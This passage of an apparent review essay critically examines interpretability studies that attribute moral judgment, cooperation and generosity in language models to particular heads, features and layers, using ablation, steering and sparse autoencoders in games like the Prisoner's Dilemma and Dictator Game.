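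This is strong evidence about the average but weaker about any one model. The interval lay entirely inside the range in only 8 of the 14 models in the first frame and only 5 in the second, and it did not lie entirely above the range in any model.

Ablation gave a similar result. Replacing the candidate heads' outputs with averages removed a median of 23% of the models' preference on moral pairs and 28% on normative pairs when the prompt contained "morally". Without the word, the losses were 18% and 21%. Ablating random groups of ten heads removed about 1% on moral pairs. In a stricter control, ablating random heads from the same layers as the candidates removed only 3% with the word and 2% without it. Other heads in these layers therefore don't share the candidates' importance, and calling this a finding about "moral layers" would be misleading.

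The depth at which the judgment appeared also depended more on wording than on morality. When the researchers patched the residual stream at the final position, half of the preference had appeared by 53% of the network's depth without "morally" and by 67% with it. With the word included, the layer at which half had appeared was the same for moral and normative pairs, or differed by one, in 13 of the 14 models. Someone who compared moral prompts containing "morally" with other prompts lacking it could easily mistake the effect of that word for a "late moral layer".

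These heads seem to help with evaluation in general. A later test used 58 descriptive pairs about good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle, that didn't judge anyone's conduct. In the frame without "morally", the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on normative ones, and 1.22 times their share on pairs about things. Language models, not people, had checked the 58 pairs.

The result may not carry over fully to games, because agents in games usually choose between two labelled moves. When the models chose between "Option A" and "Option B", ablating the candidate heads removed 24% of the preference on moral pairs, but it had a larger effect than ablating any of the 20 random groups in only 6 of the 14 models. The evidence for a shared evaluation circuit is much stronger for words like "good" and "wrong" than for choices.

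### Features that followed a word

The same study also looked for moral features using 14 sparse autoencoders, each of which contained between 37 and 222 features that separated moral from neutral prompts. The researchers then swapped the endings of the prompts and measured the average activations of 91 of these features in layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B.

| Content | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
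|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Most of the activation came from the ending. A neutral phrase followed by "morally" activated the features far more than a moral phrase followed by "typically". On the new pairs, descriptive phrases ending in "morally" produced 70% to 99% of the activation that moral phrases did, depending on the autoencoder.

The features respond mainly to the word at the position where the researchers read them. On moral pairs, "ethically" produced about 79% of the activation that "morally" did, "socially" 50% and "logically" 31%. Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" and ending it in "is" produced only 18%, about the same as no cue.

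These results are better evidence about the autoencoders than about the models, which could contain moral features that the autoencoders missed. When the prompt ended in "morally", 13 of the 14 autoencoders reproduced the difference between the two versions of a pair less accurately than a prediction of no difference would have.

### What remained specific to morality

The models could identify which standard applied. When given five example sentences and then a phrase ending in "is a matter of", they ranked the raters' choice as the most probable standard for 81% to 92% of prompts, compared with 20% by guessing. A classifier also recovered the standard from the candidate heads' output with 83% accuracy, but it did equally well with random heads. This information is therefore widely available and doesn't explain why the candidate heads matter.

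Some of the information affected moral judgments specifically. In the eight smallest models, the researchers estimated the direction in the residual stream that promotes moral words over words for the other standards. Removing this direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of these models, and weakened the preference on other pairs less or not at all. This is fairly good evidence of a specific effect, because the researchers derived the direction from vocabulary rather than from the test pairs. But the effect is small, and it nearly disappeared when the prompt contained "morally".

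Ablating a few hundred neurons reduced the preference on moral pairs by 5% to 9% in four Llama models, with little effect on normative pairs. A further control weakened this result by using "twins", two almost identical situations where one is mainly a moral matter and the other a matter of prudence. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt was paired with driving off without fastening your own. In Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the neurons reduced the preference by 5.9% for the moral twins and 5.4% for the prudential ones. The neurons apparently respond more to the kind of situation than to the moral standard.

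Earlier work also located moral content in directions and features. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, in 14 models. They selected features by comparing moral violations with breaches of social convention in the same format, and steering with these features shifted the models' moral judgments. These results are consistent with those of Liga and colleagues, because a network can represent morality separately and still use general-purpose components to make moral judgments.

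A matched control for forgiveness could keep the agent's payoffs and the history of the game the same but tell the agent that a random device chose the "opponent's" moves, so there is nobody to forgive. If a head accounts for the same share of the effect in both versions, it probably helps the agent respond to losses or choose a move, and "forgiveness head" is too specific a name.

### Do deontology and utilitarianism have separate pathways?

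Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models process different ethical frameworks separately. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, looked for layers where utilitarian and deontological reasoning diverge, and intervened there. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit probes to every attention head on deontological and utilitarian questions, and keep the heads that predict the answers to both.
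2. In each feed-forward block, find the neurons whose input weights align with the output matrix's entry for "deontology", and do the same for "utilitarianism".
3. Call a layer a branch point if it has at least one shared head and the two sets of neurons overlap little.
4. To favour utilitarianism, recompute the neurons found only for deontology as if the shared heads had no output. Leave the other neurons unchanged.

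The method was tested on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, using three older chat models. The table shows the probability of "utilitarianism" as a percentage of the combined probability of "utilitarianism" and "deontology", measured directly after the words "From a".

| Model | No intervention | Set to utilitarian | Set to deontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
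| Yi-1.5-6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Five of the six interventions worked as intended, but Vicuna became less utilitarian when steered towards utilitarianism. The measure also resembles the selection method because both use the frameworks' names. An intervention on neurons aligned with the word "deontology" could therefore change how often the model writes that word without changing its reasons. Yuan and colleagues report that human evaluation supported the method. Their main comparisons are with other steering methods, but applying the same intervention to random heads and neurons would better test the branch points.

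The probes in the first step may also have detected features other than ethics. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) found that probes for ethical frameworks in six models partly relied on surface features of the benchmark's templates.

The other study, *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, found directions for different frameworks that could partly substitute for one another. These directions all lie in a small shared subspace that affects how strongly a model endorses an action. Steering changed this endorsement at about the same rate as it changed the emphasis on a particular framework.

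The two findings are compatible, because vectors can be easy to tell apart and still have nearly the same effect. A deontological vector and a utilitarian one can be written as

v(D) = s + d and v(U) = s − d

where s is the part they share and d the part that separates them. Suppose s has a length of 0.97 and d, perpendicular to it, a length of 0.25. A classifier that reads only d can separate the vectors perfectly. An output that depends only on s, such as general moral approval, responds to both in the same way. The choice between the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism" may depend on d, and then the two vectors push it in opposite directions.

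Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, measured proportions close to these. In three newer models, d accounted for only 5% to 8% of the vectors' squared length. They then tested whether the vectors change a model's reasoning, using full written answers. An evaluator model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it applied each framework, giving no credit for just naming it. The test compares each vector with its competitor:

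specificity = target score with the target's vector − target score with the competitor's vector

If a Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.10 and a utilitarian vector raises it by 0.09, the Kantian vector's specificity is the difference, only 0.01. Comparison with random directions, the usual control in steering studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma, would not reveal this, because both vectors might easily raise the score more than random directions do.

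Prompting the models to use one framework separated the two scores by 0.75 to 1 point. In the main experiment, no pair of vectors produced a difference of even 1/12 of a point, the smallest that Xu and Sun had defined as useful. At the stronger of two doses, between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for word. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, made in the same way, did separate, so the method can detect a difference.

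Steering along d alone worked better at high strengths, reaching 25% to 40% of the effect of prompting before the answers deteriorated too much. At d's natural strength, it worked no better than steering along a random direction.

These results cast doubt on the idea that separate ethical pathways are easy to steer, but they don't refute *Where Paths Split*. Xu and Sun added vectors, mostly at one layer, and did not recompute selected neurons. Their main test used only eight situations, with 24 more for one setting. Two evaluator models also agreed only weakly on the Kantian score. The most useful next experiment would apply the intervention at the branch points and, as a control, at random sites, then score the reasons in the model's full answers. If the branch points are real, the reasons should change only when the intervention is applied there.

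One control is to compare a vector from the agent trained on deontological rewards with a vector from the agent trained on utilitarian rewards. If both increase forgiveness equally, the effect probably comes from something the agents share, such as a preference for cooperation.

### When several circuits explain the same behaviour

A search for the components behind a behaviour usually yields one circuit, a set of components that reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network is inactive or replaced by averages. Other circuits may reproduce the behaviour equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine a single value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, is identifiable.

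Suppose heads in layers 5, 12 and 20 each add 1 to the logit gap after an accidental defection, and the agent cooperates if they add at least 2 in total. Any two of the heads are enough, so even a search for the smallest circuit could report any of three. With ten such heads, any five of which are enough, there are 252 equally good circuits.

A single circuit can also have several interpretations. On prompts ending in "is morally", a head that responds to morality may behave the same as one that responds to any norm or one that responds to the word "morally" itself. New prompts can distinguish between these interpretations, as the normative pairs did, but not between heads that are interchangeable on every prompt. In that case, several sets of heads can produce the behaviour, and naming only one would be arbitrary.

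Sampling variation is a different problem, though it can look the same. Suppose two heads have true average effects of 0.10 and 0.09, and their effects vary independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weaker head will rank first about 16% of the time with 50 prompts, but less than 0.1% of the time with 500. More data solves this problem, but the three circuits in the earlier example would still be equally good.

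Researchers can measure this variation by repeating the search on many random samples of prompts and reporting how often each component appears. In the moral-judgment study, the heads' shares of the effect were very stable, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between random halves of the moral pairs. An individual head's rank can be less stable across related models. In three of the seven base models, the head with the largest share fell out of the top ten after instruction tuning, in one case to 74th place.

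Ablating the ten heads with the largest shares removed a median of 41% of the preference on moral pairs when the prompt contained "morally", compared with 23% for the ten candidate heads. Ablating this alternative group also affected moral and normative pairs about equally, with ratios of 1.04 with the word and 0.90 without it. The evidence that these models use shared machinery for evaluation is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular list of heads. Similarly, a claim about a forgiveness layer would be more convincing if it held for every circuit that explains the agent's behaviour about equally well.

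## Intervention studies of cooperation in language models

Researchers can increase or reduce a language model's cooperation by changing its activations during a game, but this does not by itself show that the layer they changed is the source of the cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) give the most detailed account that attributes cooperation to particular layers, in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. In their view, late layers move a model towards cooperation and the last layer partly reverses this.

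### A late rise towards cooperation

They tested four instruction-tuned models from 2024: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the system prompt told each copy to maximise its own payoff. The game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, is mutual defection. The researchers scored play by its distance from that equilibrium. If the two players cooperate in shares p and q of the rounds, the distance is

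d = √(2p² + 2q²)

A distance of 0 means both players always defected, and the maximum of 2 means both always cooperated. If both cooperate at the same rate p, the distance d is 2p.

When the prompt asked directly for a move, the three larger models cooperated in every round (distance 2.00), while Llama-3-8B cooperated about 2% of the time (distance 0.04).

To see how the 8B model arrives at its choice, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the logit lens to 50 prompts with invented histories of mutual defection. They rescaled each reading so that the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" added up to 1. "Defect" was more probable up to layer 23 of the model's 32 layers, which are numbered 0 to 31. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.952 at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 after layer 31. They call the rise a "cooperative override" and the fall a correction.

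In logits, the gap between the two moves falls from about 3.0 to −0.4 across layer 31, the last layer, so this layer directly lowers cooperation by about 3.4 logits relative to the other move. The layer might weaken whichever word is in the lead, whether or not the choice concerns cooperation. Applying the lens to unrelated two-word choices would show whether it does.

The prompts also make the final reading hard to relate to the model's play. In the games, the researchers used the model's chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. In the activation tests, they used plain text and asked the model to think step by step before naming a move. The model's most likely continuation was "Please respond with your answer", which is not a move. "Cooperate" and "Defect" may have had very little probability together at that point. If their probabilities were 0.04% and 0.06%,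 the rescaled reading would still be 0.4 for cooperation.

The same analysis of the base model, before instruction tuning, gave a reading above 0.60 by layer 13 and a peak near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, with no drop at the end. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the cooperative tendency comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning restrains it. Their conclusion is plausible, but the comparison used prompts that they have since replaced. In the first version of their paper, the instruction-tuned model's final reading was 0.377 in the main text and 0.71 in the appendix that contains this comparison. Because the readings are so unstable, the size of the difference between the two models is uncertain.

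### Five attention heads and a positive control

Next, the researchers looked for attention heads that might produce the late rise. They ranked the heads by how much attention they paid to the opponent's past moves and zero-ablated the top five. Removing any one head changed the reading by at most 0.072, and removing all five together changed it by 0.041.

A small effect like this can mean that the heads don't matter or that the ablation code doesn't work. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos therefore ran a positive control, an intervention that should have a visible effect. Removing all 32 heads of layer 10 changed the reading by 0.220, so the code did work. In the first version of the study, the code never altered an activation, so every ablation had an effect of exactly 0.000, and they presented these zeros as evidence that no head was responsible.

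The corrected experiment still doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the override is "distributed". It tested five of the model's 1,024 heads and none of its feed-forward blocks. The choice of heads was also odd, since a head that pushes towards cooperation whatever the opponent has done doesn't need to attend to the opponent's moves. An effect of 0.072 from one head isn't negligible when a whole layer of heads has an effect of 0.220. Ablating the attention and feed-forward outputs of layers 24 to 31, one at a time, would test more directly where the rise comes from.

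### Steering, clamping and random directions

The main causal test used a single archived direction, the difference between two sets of average activations at layer 22. For steering, the researchers added multiples of this direction at layers 20, 22 and 24, at every token position. A multiple of −5 raised the probability of defection from 0.607 to 0.995, and +10 raised the probability of cooperation from 0.393 to 0.821. For clamping, they fixed the activation's value along the direction at layer 22, at the final position only. As they raised that value from −30 to +30, cooperation rose steadily from 0.000 to 0.925.

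Clamping left the model's text fluent over the whole range, whereas steering at +10 produced fragments such as "BUT BE HUB CO", and at +40 the model repeated a non-Latin token. The measurement still favoured cooperation at both steering strengths, so comparing the rescaled scores of two words can give a clean result even when the model no longer produces usable text.

The study's own controls weaken the apparently strong evidence from clamping for a cooperation direction. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos extracted the direction again from three new sets of prompts. These new directions were almost identical to one another, with cosine similarities of at least 0.979, but nearly perpendicular to the archived one, with similarities of about −0.014. Two random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the archived direction is no more similar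 to the new ones than a random direction would be.

The table gives the reading for cooperation under clamping. Without an intervention it is 0.393.

| Direction | Clamped at −30 | Clamped at +30 |
|---|---|---|
| Archived | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| Re-extracted, set A | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| Re-extracted, set B | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| Re-extracted, set C | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| Random 1 | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random 2 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
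| Random 3 | 0.858 | 0.038 |

Clamping along direction A, one of the re-extracted directions, cut the reading from 0.393 to below 0.1 at both ends of the range. The researchers describe these directions as nearly inert under clamping, which is too strong given the size of this effect. The directions are still poor controls, since the reading fell along A whether the push was positive or negative.

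The random directions are a bigger problem. The researchers call their effects erratic and inconsistent in sign, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. If we reverse the third one, cooperation goes from 0.038 at −30 to 0.858 at +30, almost the full range of the archived direction. Reversing the first one gives 0.111 and 0.786. In the steering test, these two reversed directions also moved cooperation the right way at every strength reported. So two of the three random directions could be used to control cooperation fairly well. Three is a small sample, and testing a few hundred would show how unusual the archived direction is. Until then, the safest reading is that pushes of this size along many directions can change the choice.

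Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute the mismatch between the archived and new directions to the extraction's sensitivity to the sample of prompts. But the directions from three new samples agreed almost perfectly, so the archived direction was probably produced in a way that differed by more than the sample. Steering vectors are already known to be unreliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that their effects vary considerably between behaviours and are sometimes the opposite of those intended.

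Some evidence also suggests that the model doesn't normally rely on the archived direction. On the few prompts for which the researchers printed the model's text, the reading was 0.376 without an intervention and 0.389 with the value clamped at zero, which removes the direction at that point. If the model's cooperation depended on this direction, the reading should have changed more. The sample is tiny, and later layers could have restored the signal, but repeating this measurement on all the prompts would be easy and more informative than pushing the value to ±30.

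### Cooperation and the word "Cooperate"

The study's most useful tests varied the wording of the prompt. The late rise remained when the researchers removed the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" and when they rescaled the payoffs, but it disappeared when they renamed the two actions Circle and Square. The rise therefore depends on the action words, much as supposedly moral features in other models turned out to depend on the word "morally".

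A layer that raises the word "Cooperate" above "Defect" could, for example, simply favour pleasant words. Its effect would then be unrelated to the opponent's conduct or anyone's payoff, so it would be a mistake to call it a forgiveness layer or a welfare layer. Tennant and colleagues trained agents that chose between "action1" and "action2", and those agents might not show this effect.

Another change of wording, a neutral framing that kept the action words, raised Llama-3-8B's cooperation from 2% to 100% under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely token. Its layer readings, which were supposed to explain its play, stayed the same, so they don't account for this change.

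Greedy decoding exaggerates the change. With ordinary sampling, cooperation under the neutral framing averaged 51%, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between runs. But even 51% is far above 2%, and the late rise can't explain a difference between two prompts if it is the same in both. The readings might have differed if the researchers had taken them with the chat template and direct question they used in the games.

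Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Play came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of the games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B. The low rates for most of the models suggest that the action words had not merely been hiding an ability to find equilibria.

The researchers also state that no model locked into cooperation in any of the dilemmas among these games, but their results for individual games fit this claim less well. Six of the 48 games had the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under greedy decoding, the 8B model's distance from equilibrium was below 0.1 in four of them and 1.96, or about 98% cooperation, in the other two. With sampling, it was still 1.92 in one of these two. The model can evidently cooperate almost all the time without seeing the word "Cooperate", so the rise triggered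 by that word is at best one of several ways the same behaviour can arise.

### Does the final correction predict behaviour?

The researchers also applied the logit lens to two of the larger models. Both showed the late surge, but their final readings differed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the size of the final correction "rank-matches" how the models behave when they reason step by step. If so, the last layer's contribution would explain a difference between models, which is the usual kind of claim in layer attribution.

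| Model | Final reading for cooperation | Distance from equilibrium, direct question | Distance from equilibrium, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.393 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.589 | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.821 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The study's own figures contradict the ranking. In the argument, Llama-3-70B is the model that cooperates fully, but its distance from equilibrium play in the reasoning condition is 0.00, which by the measure's definition means constant defection. Llama-3-70B therefore has the highest reading for cooperation but cooperated least. The rank correlation between the readings and cooperation is −0.5, although the two Llama models cooperated almost equally.

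The readings fit the direct question better, since the 8B model has the lowest reading and the lowest cooperation. But the other two models are tied at 2.00, so there is no full ranking to match. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence, because three models have only six possible orders, which gives a one-in-six chance of matching by luck.

The reading for the 70B also depends heavily on the procedure. It was 0.452 with the prompts and code of an earlier version, between the 8B's reading and an even choice (0.5), and 0.821 with the current ones. A comparison between models requires many more models, as well as readings that stay on the same side of 0.5 when researchers revise their prompts.

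### What changed after the first version

The paper has changed a lot since its first version, and an appendix to the current version explains several of the corrections. Anyone citing it for a claim about layers should check which version the claim comes from.

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B's play without reasoning | Full cooperation, like the other models | Almost constant defection |
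| Accuracy of a probe for the opponent's play | 95.9% at layer 0, falling to 54.8% at layer 31 | 100% at every layer |
| Accuracy of a probe for the equilibrium move | At most 56.1%, at layer 2 | Withdrawn |
| Highest logit-lens reading for cooperation | 0.840 | 0.952 |
| Effect of ablating five heads together | 0.000 | 0.041 |
| Layers used for steering | 0, 1 and 2 | 20, 22 and 24 |

The probe results matter most for claims about "context" layers. In the first version, falling accuracy suggested that the model takes in the opponent's last move at the start and uses it up while reaching a decision. This pattern does not appear with the current prompts. In each prompt's history, the opponent always makes the same move, so a probe can tell the histories apart perfectly at any depth. The researchers point out that this shows only that the information is present, not that the model tracks a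 varied history.

The withdrawn result came from a probe meant to predict whether the model would choose the equilibrium move. Its low accuracy had supported the conclusion that the model had no dedicated module for equilibrium play. The researchers later found that the apparent signal came from mixing games played with two versions of their code. They can't repeat the test on the current prompts, because the 8B model ranks "Defect" above "Cooperate" on all 100 of them and a probe needs examples of both.

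Steering, by contrast, gave nearly the same results in both versions. In the first, a multiple of −5 produced 99.2% defection and a multiple of +10 produced 88.7% cooperation. If both descriptions of the method are accurate, steering controlled the choice about equally well from the first three layers and from layers 20 to 24, so its success does not show which layers produce the choice.

The researchers deserve credit for documenting these errors, and the positive control and random directions make the current version much easier to assess. But all its causal tests use one 8-billion-parameter model and measure a choice between two words after a plain-text prompt. They don't yet establish how that model makes its moves in a game.

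### Giving money away in the Dictator Game

In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. The first player has no opponent's move to forgive, so the game measures generosity more cleanly than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct plays the game.

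A sparse autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths f from an activation h and then rebuilds h from them. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the standard form:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the copy ĥ resemble h while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Each feature's direction is one column of W_dec, and researchers can steer a model along it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the features as linear probes that come without labels, so someone still has to work out what each one responds to. The paper also cautions that the list of features may be incomplete.

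Zhang and colleagues used a toolkit with about 8.4 million features across the model's 32 layers. They compared two prompts that differed in one word, telling the model that it was a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Out of $100, the generous version gave away 49.1% on average and the selfish one 22.1%. With neither word in the prompt, the model gave 46.4%. The researchers scored each feature by how far the difference between the two activations pointed along its direction:

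score = (h(generous) − h(selfish)) · d

They used nine pairs of prompts, with variations such as a different sum or "prosocial" instead of "generous". From the features that scored consistently across these pairs, they selected the 2,048 with the largest average scores.

These features were most common in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20. That peak comes from reading activations, without testing any layer's effect on generosity. The features were also ranked by raw score. Activations differ in size between layers, so a layer with larger activations can supply more high-scoring features without being more important for generosity.

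The interventions covered every layer except the first and last at once. The researchers replaced the features' strengths under one prompt with those recorded under the other, and giving moved strongly in the expected direction. They had also divided some of the features into "System 2" features, which were more active on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, and "System 1" features, which were more active on quicker judgments, such as whether a sentence is positive. Setting the 328 System 2 features to their selfish values reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the 327 System 1 features and 0.6 for a random group of unclassified features.

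Those results show that the choice of features matters, which many steering studies do not establish. System 1 features were more common in layers 13 to 20 and System 2 features in layers 21 to 26, but the two groups also differ in content, so the results cannot be attributed to layer alone. Separating the effects of depth and content would require comparing the two groups within the same layer, or patching one layer's features at a time.

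Zhang and colleagues then combined the features into a steering vector for each layer and applied it, with no further adjustment, to other games. In the Trust Game, a player sends money, which is tripled before it reaches the recipient, and the recipient may return some of it. The average amount sent rose from 16.4% to 43.2% of the player's money with positive steering and fell to 2.8% with negative steering. Contributions in a public goods game and offers in the Ultimatum Game, where the recipient can reject the division, also rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering.

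This transfer is impressive, but the study doesn't fully exclude the possibility that steering may simply favour larger numbers, since the more generous answer is also the larger number in all these games. Positive steering also raised the minimum offer that the model would accept in the Ultimatum Game, which isn't generous, though it does fit a preference for equal shares. Some of the features also promote particular answers directly: one in layer 28 promotes "zero" and "0", and one in layer 23 promotes "split" and "50".

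As a control, the researchers steered the model on three short arithmetic puzzles and found almost no change in its answers, which rules out a shift in all numerical output. The test is lenient, though, because each puzzle has one right answer, to which the model may already assign a high probability, while a division of money has many reasonable answers. Asking the model how much money it would keep would be a stricter control, because a generosity vector should make that number smaller.

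Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered a model along an altruism vector at one fixed layer. Its average gift in the Dictator Game rose from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Steering against the vector had weaker and less consistent effects, and Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. If so, making an agent generous and making it selfish may also depend on different layers.

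Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim that their override explains this asymmetry, but they found the opposite asymmetry in their own experiments. Per unit of steering, pushing towards defection moved the logit gap about five times as far as pushing towards cooperation.

### Features that change play in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, avoided some of the problems with wording. The prompt described a choice between two investment projects, green and blue, with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, where choosing green meant cooperating. Each test covered all 64 possible histories of three rounds and measured the model's choice in the fourth. Chojnacki also looked for steering strengths at which "green" and "blue" together kept nearly all the probability. In an unsteered example, the two words had probabilities of 56% and 43%, so the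 measurement captured what the model would write next.

Chojnacki steered Gemma-2B in both directions with each of the 2,339 autoencoder features that were active somewhere in the prompt. Unlike most steering studies, these almost 300,000 runs show what steering does when nobody has picked the feature for its meaning. The table shows the average probability of defection for some of the notable features in three models, from the paper's appendix.

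| Feature | Model | Feature added | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Gemma-2B | 80% | 4% |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 22% | 69% |
| Trust | Gemma-2B | 50% | 47% |
| Environment | Gemma-2-2B | 34% | 84% |
| Environment | Llama-3-8B | 42% | 95% |
| Good or bad faith | Llama-3-8B | 75% | 47% |

The "blue" feature works as a positive control, since promoting the name of a move should make the model choose it. The other results show that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. "Trust" seems the most relevant concept in the table, but it had almost no effect. "Environment" has no obvious connection with the game, yet in Llama-3-8B it moved the choice by 53 percentage points, nearly twice as much as "good or bad faith".

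Chojnacki nevertheless singles out "good faith" as the most promising feature for making agents safer. It is unclear whether adding the feature makes the model more cooperative, as its name suggests, or less. In the main text, adding it lowers defection to 47% and subtracting it raises defection to 75%, but the appendix reverses the two figures. The 28-point difference in the paper's abstract is between these two steered conditions. Llama-3-8B defected about 70% of the time without steering, so steering reduced defection from its normal level by at most 23 points.

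These averages cover all 64 histories, so they don't distinguish forgiveness from cooperation in general. The design would allow that distinction, because half of the histories end with the opponent defecting.

Chojnacki steered each model at a single layer, the one where the autoencoder was attached. The "good faith" feature, for example, is in layer 25 of Llama-3-8B. The experiment did not compare that layer with any other, so its results concern features rather than layers.

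### An experiment that would test the layers

Researchers in these studies changed cooperation or giving by intervening on the first three layers, layers 20 to 24, layer 25, or nearly all layers together. None of the studies compared every layer under the same conditions, which is necessary to support a claim about one layer.

A good starting point is the wording experiment by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, in which the same 8B model, under greedy decoding, cooperates 2% of the time with one framing and 100% with another. Both prompts use the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Researchers could run the two prompts with the chat template, ask directly for a move, and copy what each attention and feed-forward block adds at the final position from one run into the other. If the late override affects behaviour, copying the outputs of layers 24 to 30 should carry over much of the difference in the logit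 gap. The unchanged layer readings suggest that it might not, and patching earlier layers, or the positions of the words that differ, may matter more.

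## Tests in small agents and in systems whose workings are known

Nobody knows which layers of a language model produce forgiveness, so a layer attribution can't be checked against a known answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscientists' methods for studying brains on a microprocessor, whose workings engineers already understand.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

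"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" simulated all 3,510 transistors in the processor of an early Atari games console while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The paper tested whether each game still drew its first frame when a single transistor was jammed "on". Jamming 1,560 of the transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two of them and 186 stopped only one. The others had no effect.

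Each of those 186 transistors is needed for one game and not for the other two, but transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game. A transistor looks specific to Donkey Kong if that game depends on its operation before the first frame and the other two don't.

Testing only three games makes this mistake easy. Suppose a third of all games need a certain transistor to start. If researchers pick three games at random, exactly one will need it 44% of the time. With 20 games, that happens only 0.3% of the time. A layer that affects forgiveness but not two comparison behaviours may look specific for the same reason.

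Jonas and Kording argue that their experiment would have been more informative if they had controlled the code, for example by making the chip repeat one operation. They also used only one replacement value, and jamming the transistors "off" might have produced a different list.

Recording activity without intervening was also misleading. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the study's five examples directly controls that brightness.

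A chip is a harsher test than a neural network in one way, because it has little redundancy. In this chip, 44% of the transistors were vital to every game, whereas most language models still work after losing a layer. The amount of damage may therefore differ in networks, but the reasoning about specificity still applies.

### Saliency maps and changes to the game

Researchers have often explained game-playing agents with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small area and measure how much the agent's logits change. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on these maps, but only three of the claims came with further experiments.

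They then tested three explanations themselves, using versions of Atari games in which they could change the game's state and not just the pixels.

The first concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A saliency map highlighted a gap in the bricks, consistent with the popular idea that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. If the map reflected a general ability to recognise tunnels, the highlighting should have followed the gap when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern. The researchers did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at some tunnels, but the map is poor evidence that it does.

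In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own figure, perhaps because the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. To test this, the researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less, usually because it died early, so it did use the score. But the saliency hardly changed, and its changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The saliency map had identified an input the agent used, but it did not predict how the agent would respond when that input changed.

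The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because these seemed more salient. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames. This is slightly overstated, since one of the five enemies had a clear correlation of −0.28. But when they moved salient enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five, so an observer who found a real pattern in the recordings could still have been wrong about its cause.

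### Redirecting an agent in a maze

Some attributions have held up much better. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. This gave the researchers a precise behaviour to explain, the agent's choice of direction at the square where the two routes separate.

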